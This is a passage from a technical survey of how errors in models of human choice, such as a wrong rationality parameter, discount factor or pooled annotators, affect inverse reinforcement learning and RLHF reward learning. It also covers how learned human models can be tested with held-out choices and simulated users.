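The number c comes from the condition, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against a reward parameter, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. This must hold for both the true behaviour and the assumed model. Such a curve has at most one peak, so an action that becomes less likely as the parameter rises can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues find this natural. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better.

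But the paper also gives a simple example that breaks the condition. On a grid of nine squares, the value of moving up is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is higher. Moving up is the best choice if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The same can happen with a road that leads to two destinations, so the condition is a stronger assumption than the chocolate example suggests.

Even if the condition holds, the limit can be too high to be useful. For a choice between tea and coffee under the Boltzmann rule, the curvature is β² × P(tea) × P(coffee), and c is its lowest value over the range of gaps that the system allows. If the person's β is 2 and the range is −2 to 2, c is 0.07 and the limit on the squared error is 1.9, while the actual squared error is 1. If the range is −5 to 5, c falls to 0.0002 and the limit rises to 739, although the squared difference between two gaps in that range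 can't exceed 100. The limit rises this much because a person with β = 2 and a gap of 5 almost never picks the worse drink, so a slightly different gap would hardly change their choices.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for two specific biases. If a person has wrong beliefs about what their actions lead to, the divergence is at most proportional to the largest error in those beliefs. If the person discounts the future differently from what the system assumes, the limit is

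2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ) × (1 − γ′))

where γ and γ′ are the true and assumed discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500, which rules out almost nothing. The formula proves that the divergence disappears as the bias does, but we need experiments to see how large the errors are for realistic biases.

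### Experiments with simulated and real people

In the first experiments, an agent crosses an 8-by-4 grid to reach a goal worth 3. The grid also has lava to avoid and a waypoint worth only 1, which the agent can't leave. Each move has a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The system has to infer the goal's value, given that it is between 1 and 4.

Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go wrong, which made them too keen to head for the goal. Others discounted the future too steeply and preferred the waypoint. The system treated all of them as unbiased people whose only errors were random. In all three versions of the grid, a small divergence led to a small error in the value of the goal, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The size of the bias predicted the error less reliably, because in one grid both the error and the divergence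 rose faster with the bias than in the other two.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

The researchers then recorded ten real people playing a simplified version and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used the network as the true policy, in place of the players. The system modeled the players as a mixture of this network and a nearly optimal player. The error in the inferred position fell as the network's share of the mixture increased.

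This is some evidence that better models lead to better rewards, but the test was easy. Increasing the network's share moves the model straight towards the policy it is supposed to describe, and at 100% the two are identical. A real improvement may correct one bias but leave another. The system also had only one number to learn in every experiment, and was given its range in advance.

### What the Boltzmann rule tolerates

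Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the choice model do no harm. They assume unlimited data, so the system knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. The system then picks a reward function that would produce this behaviour under its assumed model.

"No harm" has two definitions here. The weaker requires the learned reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true one does.

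A system that assumes the Boltzmann rule meets the weaker requirement if, in every situation, the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. It doesn't matter how often they make each mistake. The system meets the stronger requirement only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule, but their β can have any value.

The true β may even depend on the person's reward function. Skalse and Abate's results apply only if some reward function that the system considers can reproduce the person's exact choice probabilities. They therefore don't contradict the earlier example, in which the system took a user at 80° for a user at 120°. The size of the reward was fixed in that example, so no preference that the system considered could reproduce the user's exact choice probabilities.

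Their two results also imply what happens if β varies with the situation, as it does for a streaming customer who picks songs casually and films carefully. The best policies stay the same, because the customer still picks the best option most often in both cases. The ranking of the other policies can change. Let the shortfall of an action be the difference between its long-run value and that of the best action in the same situation. A system that assumes one β everywhere then infers

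inferred shortfall = (true β in this situation / assumed β) × true shortfall

A policy's shortfall from the best policy is the discounted sum of its actions' shortfalls, weighted by how often it takes them. The system therefore gives too much weight to mistakes in situations where the person is careful. This does no harm if a service can offer both the best songs and the best films, but a service that can improve only one of them may choose the wrong one, as the earlier example showed. However, if the highest β is k times the lowest and the system ranks one policy above another, the higher-ranked policy's true shortfall is at most k times the other's.

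Other models are less robust. The assumption that people always act optimally is not robust to any error. The maximum-entropy model, which gives the person a bonus for acting randomly, is robust to a wrong weight on that bonus, but to no other error if the learned reward has to preserve the whole ranking.

Confusing the maximum-entropy model with the Boltzmann rule can even make the wrong policy look best. Suppose one road leads to a café with one dish worth 1, and another leads to a café with ten dishes worth 0 each. Ignoring discounting, a person who follows the maximum-entropy model with an entropy bonus of weight 1 values the second café at ln(10), or about 2.3, because it gives them more room to act randomly. They take the second road 79% of the time. A system that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that the second road is better, although it leads to worse food.

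### Two ways to measure a wrong reward

A learned reward function that ranks almost all policies correctly is better than one that gets everything backwards, but the 2023 paper counts both as failures. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance between reward functions called STARC. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Remove everything that can't affect the ranking of policies. For a single choice, this means subtracting the average value of the options. In longer tasks, it also means removing, for example, any bonus for reaching a place that the agent has to repay with interest on leaving.
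2. Multiply what is left by a positive number so that its length is 1, which removes differences in scale.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. This table compares it with the squared error that Hong and colleagues use, with the value of coffee fixed at 0:

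| True values | Learned values | Squared error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea 1 | Tea 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tea 1, cocoa 2 | Tea 2, cocoa 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Tea 0.001 | Tea −0.001 | 0.000004 | 1 |

By Skalse and Abate's formula, two reward functions at right angles are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. Skalse and Abate nevertheless describe 0.5 as close to orthogonal, meaning that the two reward functions are almost unrelated. In the second row, the system is wrong about the best drink but right about the worst.

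In the first row, the person has β = 2 but the system assumes β = 1, so the learned reward is twice the true reward. The squared error is 1 here and would be 100 if the true gap between tea and coffee were 10. The STARC distance is 0 in both cases because the learned reward still ranks tea above coffee. Skalse and Abate can therefore prove that the Boltzmann model tolerates any constant error in β when the learned reward is judged by STARC distance, although the same error in β can make the squared error arbitrarily large.

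The third row is the reverse case, where the squared error is almost zero although the learned reward function ranks the drinks the wrong way round. Skalse and Abate argue from examples like these two that squared distance is not a useful measure of how different two reward functions are. In their longer 2024 paper, they add that STARC distances give both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, and that any other distance with this property is the same up to constant factors.

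The choice between the measures should depend on what the reward function is for. Ignoring the doubling, as STARC does, is fine if a system only has to rank policies, but not if the system weighs the reward against a fee or a waiting time in fixed units. STARC also ignores how much is at stake. The person in the third row hardly cares which drink they get, so serving coffee lowers their reward by only 0.001, but the STARC distance is as large as it can be.

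Hong and colleagues compared parameters instead of performance because people often want to use a reward function in a new environment, and some environments turn a small disagreement between two reward functions into a large loss. They could not derive any limit on that loss without knowing the new environment. STARC does not solve this problem, because it compares rankings for one particular environment and discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that none of the standard choice models can guarantee the correct optimal policies after a change in the discount factor or in the effects of actions, even if the choice model is correct.

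### Small errors in discounting and beliefs

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate also showed that no standard choice model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. At the time, they required only that the learned reward function have exactly the right best policies. They presumed that the reward function would be approximately right if the assumptions were approximately right.

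Their 2024 paper contradicts this. Any error in the discount factor or about the effects of actions, however small, prevents the system from guaranteeing a STARC distance of less than 0.5 for every possible reward function. These results cover optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy people.

For example, suppose a person discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 per step, and the system assumes 0.96. The person can take an action that gives them a reward of −950 now and 1,000 at the next step. The action is worth −950 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 0 to them, so they take it half the time. A second person has the opposite tastes, so the same action gives them 950 now and −1,000 at the next step. It is also worth 0 to them, so they take it half the time too.

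With a discount factor of 0.96, the action would be worth +10 to the first person and −10 to the second. By that standard, the two reward functions have opposite rankings and a STARC distance of 1. But the system observes the same behaviour from both people, so it infers the same reward function for both, and that function must be at least 0.5 away from one of the true ones. The theorem holds whichever of the two discount factors we use as the standard.

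Reducing the error in the discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because the payments can be larger. If the system assumes a discount factor of 0.951 and the payments are 9,500 and 10,000, the person still takes the action half the time, and the action is again worth +10 or −10 at that discount factor.

Wrong beliefs about the world work in the same way. Somebody who thinks a coin is fair is indifferent to taking an even-money bet of 1,000 on either side. If the system thinks the coin comes up heads 51% of the time, it values the bet at +20 for somebody who wins on heads and −20 for somebody who wins on tails, even though both people behave identically.

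Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. Under the Boltzmann rule, or any other choice model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two people can have almost opposite rankings and still behave almost identically. With β = 1, the person in the third row of the table picks tea 50.025% of the time, while somebody with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time. It would take millions of choices to tell them apart reliably, and a very slight error in the choice model could reverse the inferred preference. The error hardly matters to this person, but the example with the payments shows that more can be at stake even when the difference in behaviour is small.

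### Why both can be right

Hong and colleagues prove that the harm from a wrong discount factor has a limit, and Skalse and Abate prove that this harm cannot be limited to a STARC distance below 0.5. These results are compatible because Hong and colleagues' conditions exclude the cases that Skalse and Abate use.

In the example with the payments, suppose the action costs 950 × θ now and gives back 1,000 × θ later, where θ is unknown and can be negative. A person with a discount factor of 0.95 takes the action half the time for every θ. The curve is therefore flat, when it has to bend downwards, so no c above 0 exists and the theorem does not apply. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward function fits the data best under the true choice model, but here every value of θ fits equally well.

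Skalse and Abate criticise both assumptions. They point out that several reward functions usually fit real data equally well. They also call strong log-concavity opaque, and object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it normally holds. Hong and colleagues found the pattern they expected in their experiments, but this supports the condition only indirectly. Hong and colleagues themselves list both assumptions as limitations, and warn that anyone who relies on their limit when log-concavity fails could unknowingly get a catastrophically wrong reward function.

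The conditions are easier to meet when the system has little to learn. In the grid experiments, the waypoint's value was fixed at 1 and the goal's value had to be between 1 and 4, so the system could not have inferred that somebody disliked the goal, however wrong its discount factor was. A designer who represents the reward function with a large neural network usually has no such protection, so Skalse and Abate's results are more relevant in that case.

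Skalse and Abate's approach has limits, most of which they acknowledge. A single pair of reward functions can make a choice model fail their test, even if the model works well for almost all others. For example, somebody who is exactly indifferent to exchanging 950 for 1,000 may be rare. The results also assume unlimited data, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether something similar holds for hyperbolic discounting, which often describes people better.

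The negative results may not hold if the system considers only plausible reward functions. For example, if a person gets a reward from only one kind of event, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so using a wrong discount factor does no harm. If the true reward function has a 95% probability of belonging to some plausible set, and the system always picks its answer from that set, any guarantee for the set holds with at least 95% probability.

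But it is hard to be sure the set contains the true reward function. If β is wrong, the set may also need to contain a rescaled version of that function, as in the earlier example with the biscuits and the cake.

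## What do these errors do to language models trained on human comparisons?

Chatbot developers commonly train their models on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a public data set of human judgements about language models. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another answered "Cyril Ramaphosa" and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer.

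The developers fit a reward model to many such choices. The reward model is often a language model that outputs a single score instead of the next word. They adjust its weights until the Bradley–Terry formula, with β at 1, gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability. Then they train the chatbot to maximize the score of its answers minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the two models' answer probabilities. Without this penalty, the chatbot may learn to give answers that score well because of flaws in the reward model, not because they are better.

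### Why the size of the reward matters

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the better one has a reward that is higher by some gap. Let p be the probability that the chatbot gives the better answer, and p₀ the same probability before training. Raising p increases the average reward but also the penalty. The best p is the one at which a further increase would add as much penalty as reward:

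gap = λ × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))]

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap / λ). With any number of answers, the optimum is

P(answer) is proportional to P_start(answer) × exp(reward / λ)

If the annotators choose with some β and the reward model assumes 1, the learned rewards are β times the true ones. The exponent becomes β × reward / λ, the same as with the true rewards and a penalty weight of λ / β, so an error in β has the same effect as an error in λ. The scale of the rewards matters here because training weighs them against a penalty in fixed units.

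Suppose the true gap is 1, λ is 1, and both answers are equally likely at first. The chatbot should give the better answer 73% of the time. It does so 95% of the time if the annotators have β = 3, and only 62% if they have β = 0.5.

The 95% chatbot gives the better answer more often than the 73% chatbot, but it also departs further from the starting model, and the developers chose λ to set how much departure an improvement is worth. The true reward minus the penalty is 0.50 for the starting model, 0.62 for the 73% chatbot, and 0.45 for the 95% chatbot. By the developers' own standard, the training that produced the 95% chatbot made it worse than the starting model.

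The error can also change which answer the chatbot usually gives. If the starting model gives the better answer 10% of the time, training should raise this to 23%. With annotators at β = 3, training raises it to 69% instead.

A developer can cause this error by improving the data. Replacing careless annotators with careful ones widens the gaps between learned rewards, so the chatbot moves further from its starting point unless the developer also raises λ. Majority voting has a similar effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many developers use it to combine several people's judgements into one label. If five annotators each pick the better answer 73% of the time, their majority picks it 88% of the time. A reward model fitted to the majority labels learns a reward gap of 1.95 between the two answers instead of 1, as if β had almost doubled.

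Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. Liu and colleagues derive DPO from the same optimum and Bradley–Terry formula, so if β is wrong, the trained probabilities are wrong by the same factor in the exponent.

Developers can work around a constant error by trying several values of λ and keeping the chatbot whose answers people like best, or by limiting the KL divergence directly instead of penalising it. Tripling all the rewards doesn't change which chatbot has the highest average reward within a fixed limit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that every solution with a penalty is also the best solution under some limit.

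Neither approach works if β varies between prompts. Suppose annotators have β = 3 on factual questions and β = 0.5 on questions of tone, and the true gap is 1 for both. Training then shifts the log-odds six times as far on factual questions as on questions of tone, whatever λ is.

A small λ also makes other errors in the reward model more harmful. If the reward model overrates one answer by 0.1, the odds of that answer rise by about 11% when λ = 1, but become 7.4 times as high when λ = 0.05.

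### Pooling careful and careless annotators

The standard reward model treats all annotators as one person. Suppose all of them agree on how much better one answer is than another, but half have β = 3 and half have β = 0.5. On a prompt where the gap is 1, the careful half picks the better answer 95% of the time and the careless half 62% of the time. The average is 79%, so the reward model learns a gap of 1.31. On a prompt where the gap is 2, the average is 86% and the learned gap is 1.85.

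The second gap should be twice the first, but it is only 1.4 times as large. Careful annotators already pick the better answer almost every time, so increasing the gap hardly changes their choices, and careless annotators still make many mistakes. Pooling keeps the right answer ahead on both prompts but shrinks large differences more than small ones, so no single λ can correct the distortion.

If annotators also disagree, pooling their comparisons can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer answer A by 1 and have β = 3, while 60% prefer answer B by 1 and have β = 0.5. A wins 61% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks A first, although most annotators prefer B and all of them feel equally strongly. The same thing happened in the example of Ann, Bob and the window.

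### What comparisons cannot reveal

A developer who sees A win 79% of its comparisons with B can't tell what kind of annotators produced this result. Here are three possibilities, with the share of annotators who would repeat their choice if asked again (assuming they don't remember the first time):

| Annotators | Choose A | Would repeat their choice |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer A by 1 and have β = 1.31 | 79% | 67% |
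| All prefer A by 1; half have β = 3, half β = 0.5 | 79% | 72% |
| 79% prefer A, 21% prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes | 79% | 100% |

If each person answers only once, the three groups produce the same data, even though they need different chatbots. Everyone in the first two groups would be happier with A, but a fifth of the users in the third want B.

The difficulty extends beyond this example. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons between two answers cannot identify hidden types of annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. A ranking helps because it links several choices by one person. Asking the same person the same question twice would also separate the groups in the table, but *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that widely used data sets rarely include repeated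 judgments of the same output by the same person.

### Estimating β for each annotator

When a data set records who made each choice, developers can fit the Bradley–Terry formula with a separate β for each annotator and one shared reward function. They still have to fix one annotator's β or the scale of the reward, because the choices determine only the product of β and the reward.

If the annotators do share a reward function, the potential gain is large. For two nearly equal answers, the information in one comparison is proportional to β², so one choice by somebody with β = 3 gives as much information as 36 choices by somebody with β = 0.5. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use this difference to decide whom to ask as well as what to ask.

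Using a single β per person assumes that the person is equally reliable on every topic, which is the method's main limitation. Some newer methods let β vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. Others give each annotator or group their own reward function. A developer then has to decide whether the chatbot should serve the average user, each group or each individual, and better estimates of β don't settle that.

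Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured the effect of one kind of adjustment for individual annotators, using ratings from 0 to 100 rather than choices. The adjustment gives each annotator a straight line that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating. The line's offset is the rating they give an answer that scores 0, and its slope is the number of points they add per unit of score.

The slope is the closest thing here to β, but somebody who uses the whole scale has a steep slope even if their ratings are erratic. β would be closer to the slope divided by the size of the random errors.

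A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moves each person's slope and offset towards the average for all annotators. The weight on the person's own estimate is

variance between people / (variance between people + uncertainty of this person's estimate)

If slopes vary between people with a variance of 1, and one person's estimate has a sampling variance of 3, their own estimate gets a weight of 25% and the average gets 75%. These were the typical errors in predicting new ratings by 1,394 PRISM participants:

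| Conversion from score to rating | Error in points |
|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, moved towards the average | 23.33 |

The last method reduced the error by 8.6%, but this overstates the benefit of knowing each person's β. Most of the reduction came from the offsets, which cancel out when one person compares two answers. The slopes contributed less. Part of the reduction appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information.

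The adjustment also left the share of comparisons the model predicted correctly at 68.3%, because multiplying a person's scores by a positive number and adding a constant can't change which answer scores higher. It reduced the Bradley–Terry loss, which also depends on how confident the predictions are, by 5.7%. This reduction came from a minority of annotators, and the loss barely changed for the median comparison.

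A better-calibrated reward can still help when a chatbot trains on it, since the size of the reward matters during training. In one reinforcement learning test, Raj found that training on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1, while training on the corrected reward did not. But with Llama-family reward models that scored the coherence of answers, the method increased the prediction error in two out of three cases.

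### Is consistency a property of the person?

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether annotators' responses always reflect a preference. They examined PRISM and PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate how harmful prompts are. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

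Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had made up a preference on the spot in 14. The Bradley–Terry formula could represent the first kind of case by a gap or a β of 0. But an answer that depends on the wording of the question is not random, so it should not be treated as noise. The researchers therefore argue that adding a β for each annotator would not be enough.

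They also calculated an "inconsistency ratio" for each annotator and theme in PluriHarms, such as privacy or self-harm:

ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of equally many of their ratings picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

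This ratio differs from β, which measures how reliably somebody picks the option they value more. Suppose five privacy prompts range from harmless to dangerous, as do five violence prompts, and a careful annotator rates each set 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The annotator's ratio is slightly above 1, even if they would give the same ratings every time. Somebody who gives every privacy prompt a 30 and every violence prompt an 80 without reading further has a ratio of 0. A high ratio can therefore reflect careful distinctions rather than inconsistency.

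To separate the sources of variation in this ratio, the researchers fitted mixed-effects models to 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators. The variance between themes was 0.036, more than four times the variance between people (0.008), and 0.026 remained unexplained. Age, education, politics and the other traits they tested explained almost none of the variation. This fits Raj's finding on PRISM that, of six personal traits, only gender was reliably linked to an annotator's offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

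If β behaves like this ratio, giving each annotator a single β would miss most of the variation, and developers would do better to let β depend on the topic. But the evidence is indirect, because some themes may contain prompts that differ more in how harmful they are, which would raise everyone's ratio on those themes without anyone being less consistent.

Annotators with a ratio below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements, so it does not average out. Another possible explanation is that people who distinguish between mild and severe prompts give the mild ones lower ratings, which would raise their ratio and lower their average.

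In either case, giving more weight to annotators with a low ratio would change what the chatbot learns to treat as harmful. The researchers simulated this by drawing five annotators at a time and taking their majority vote. Using only annotators with a low ratio changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only those with a high ratio changed it on 11. (Elsewhere, they report that removing the inconsistent annotators changes 18.6% of the verdicts.) They leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

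### How much the average user can lose

Even if all annotators had the same β, comparisons would not show how much each person gains from an answer. Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can cost. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user and that users choose by the Bradley–Terry rule with a common β. They then define a method's distortion as the worst-case value of

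highest average value possible / average value the method achieves

with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what they could have had. When each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers. If users make more than one comparison each, the limit still applies to a broad class of methods that includes the standard ones.

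The limit rises with β, so more consistent users weaken the guarantee. Suppose 32% of users would gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 68% would gain 0.1 from B and nothing from A. With β = 10, the first group picks A almost every time and the second picks B 73% of the time. A and B each win about half the comparisons, although A's average value is 4.7 times as high. With β = 1, the second group is nearly indifferent and picks B only 52% of the time, so A wins 56% of the comparisons. The second group's mistakes are evidence of how little they care, and a higher β makes those mistakes less common.

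Gölz and colleagues prove the limit with one answer like A and many like B. All the answers tie, so a method can find A only by guessing.

One method achieves the limit exactly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does without a reward model and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of all comparisons. Standard training with a reward model, usually called RLHF, does worse. This table shows the best possible guarantee and the highest distortion that RLHF can have without a KL limit, which is the square of the best guarantee:

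| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. For RLHF, they prove that the distortion is at least about β when β is large, so the true value for β = 10 may be well below 25.

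With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In a version of their example with β = 10, one user in 5,000 values answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0, while everybody else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. A and B both lose to C almost every time, but B wins slightly more often because of its few supporters. If annotators almost never compare A with B directly, the reward model ranks B above A. That ranking would do no harm if the chatbot could give answer C, but suppose the starting model almost never does and the KL limit prevents it from learning to. RLHF then makes the chatbot give answer B, although A's average value is 500 times B's.

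The example requires a large mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. If developers pair answers unfavourably instead of drawing each one independently, the distortion has no upper limit at any β.

These results assume that every user gets the same chatbot. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF so that the answers can depend on which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. Each group gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average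 distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF.

Both papers assume that all users have the same β, so their guarantees don't cover the earlier example in which 40% of annotators outvoted the other 60% by choosing more consistently.

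## How can a learned model of human choices be tested?

A learned human model is fitted to records of behaviour and predicts or simulates what people will do. The simplest test is to hide some of the choices during fitting and see how well the model predicts them.

### Predicting unseen choices

The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the option the person picked). Lower is better, and a model that gives each of two options 50% scores 0.69. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 88% of the time. A model that predicts 88% scores 0.37 on average, and one that predicts 73% scores 0.43. No model given only the two drinks can average below 0.37, because the person's choices are partly random. For somebody who picks tea 73% of the time, the limit is 0.58. Because the limit varies, scores should only be compared between models tested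 on the same choices.

A model can be tested on hidden choices by the people it was trained on, or on people whose choices were all hidden. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) ran the second kind of test in *Centaur*. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and held back 10% of the participants. The resulting model, Centaur, scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for established cognitive models. Centaur therefore typically gave the chosen option a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each participant separately.

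A model that predicts choices well on average can still make large errors for particular groups of users. In the earlier example of careful and careless annotators, a single prediction of 79% was right overall but off by about 16 points for each half. To find such errors with a calibration check, we sort the held-out choices by predicted probability and see whether, for example, people pick options with a predicted probability of 80% about 80% of the time. We then repeat the check for each group of users.

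Checking each region of preference space is harder, because we can't observe preferences. Grouping users by the model's estimates is circular, since a crime fan misclassified as a comedy fan would be grouped with the comedy fans. The groups should come from a separate source, such as a survey. Even without groups, the held-out score can be useful. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, it improved as the assumed β curve came closer to the true one.

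Two models can predict choices equally well and imply different preferences. Suppose a menu always lists tea before coffee, and a guest picks tea 73% of the time. One model says that the guest values tea 1 unit more than coffee and has β = 1. Another says that the guest has no preference but picks the first item 73% of the time. Both have an expected log loss of 0.58 on held-out choices, however many we hold out. We can tell them apart by listing coffee first, because the first model still predicts 73% for tea, while the second predicts 27%.

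### Simulated users with known preferences

With simulated users, researchers set the preferences themselves, so they can measure how far the inferred preferences are from the true ones and how much reward the error costs. They can also change how the users choose and leave everything else alone. Take the earlier streaming customer, who gains 2 from better song recommendations and 1 from better film recommendations. The service assumes β = 1 and observes unlimited choices between better and worse recommendations of each kind:

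| How the customer really chooses | Inferred gain from songs | Inferred gain from films |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1 for songs and 3 for films | 2 | 3 |
| Picks the better option 90% of the time, whatever the gain | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Picks the first item half the time, otherwise β = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| At random | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a control, so if the service gets it wrong with a realistic amount of data, the choice model isn't to blame. The third row shows the reversal from the earlier example, and in the fourth the ranking is lost entirely. In the fifth row, the menu order is random, so the habit of picking the first item shrinks both gains without changing which is larger.

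*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to recommender systems. The researchers kept each trained recommender fixed and varied the simulated users. A "lazy" user always takes the top recommendation, a "uniform" user picks at random, and a "ranked" user favours items near the top. A fourth kind follows the Boltzmann rule, with an attribute such as popularity as the value and a number α in place of β. A negative α describes a user who avoids popular items. The researchers kept these users simple because they consider a realistic user at least as hard to build as a good recommender.

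One of the recommenders was a large commercial system that chose from millions of items. Simulated users who picked at random started, on average, with an item at the 50th percentile of popularity and reached the 83rd percentile after 50 steps. Almost all of the increase came with the first recommendation. These users had no preferences, so the shift must have come from the recommender. With real users, it could have reflected a taste for popular items. Yao and colleagues suggest that the system either reacted strongly to noise or treated popular items as a safe guess. Their study measured only the items users received, but the same simulated users would also work for testing inferred preferences.

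People's preferences can also change during the test. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, propose starting with an effect that psychologists have documented, turning it into a formula, simulating it, and comparing the predictions with data. Their example is Alice, who doesn't like sport but whose recommender keeps showing it to her:

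- Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often. Alice's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards sport each time. If the fraction is 10%, ten showings close 65% of the distance.
- Under hedonic adaptation, any change fades and she returns to her old level of interest.
- Under operant conditioning, she moves towards sport if it is better than she expected, and away from it if it is worse.

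The same recommendations can therefore leave her with different preferences, and a system that correctly tracks one kind of Alice may fail to track the others. Experiments can narrow down the strength of the effect. In one that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra exposure to a picture of a product raised its rating by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 if the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. They also advise rejecting formulas with implausible results, such as users who end up consuming almost only one type of content. They don't claim that their own formulas fit real recommender data.

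### Teachers with deliberate faults

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a standard benchmark of this kind for robots that learn from comparisons. A simulated teacher compares two short clips of the robot's behaviour at a time, and the robot trains on the reward function it learns from the answers. Its score is the true reward it then earns, divided by what it would have earned if it had trained on the true reward function. (For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers used success rates instead.) There are six teachers:

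| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Myopic | Pays less attention to the beginning of a clip: each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls it a tie if the clips are almost equally good |

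Each faulty teacher has only one fault, so researchers can see its effect. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that assume the Bradley–Terry model, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with the Stochastic and Mistake teachers, which give wrong answers. On the harder walking task, refusals and ties were even more useful than the Oracle's answers. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most cases. Label smoothing, a standard precaution that treats each answer as slightly less certain during training, did not help against wrong answers.

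The Mistake teacher behaves like the customer in the fourth row of the earlier table, and no single β describes this behaviour. Being right 90% of the time corresponds to β = 2.2 if two clips differ by 1, but β = 0.55 if they differ by 4. Under the Boltzmann rule, large differences produce almost no errors, so a learner using this rule will underestimate large differences when the teacher makes errors on them.

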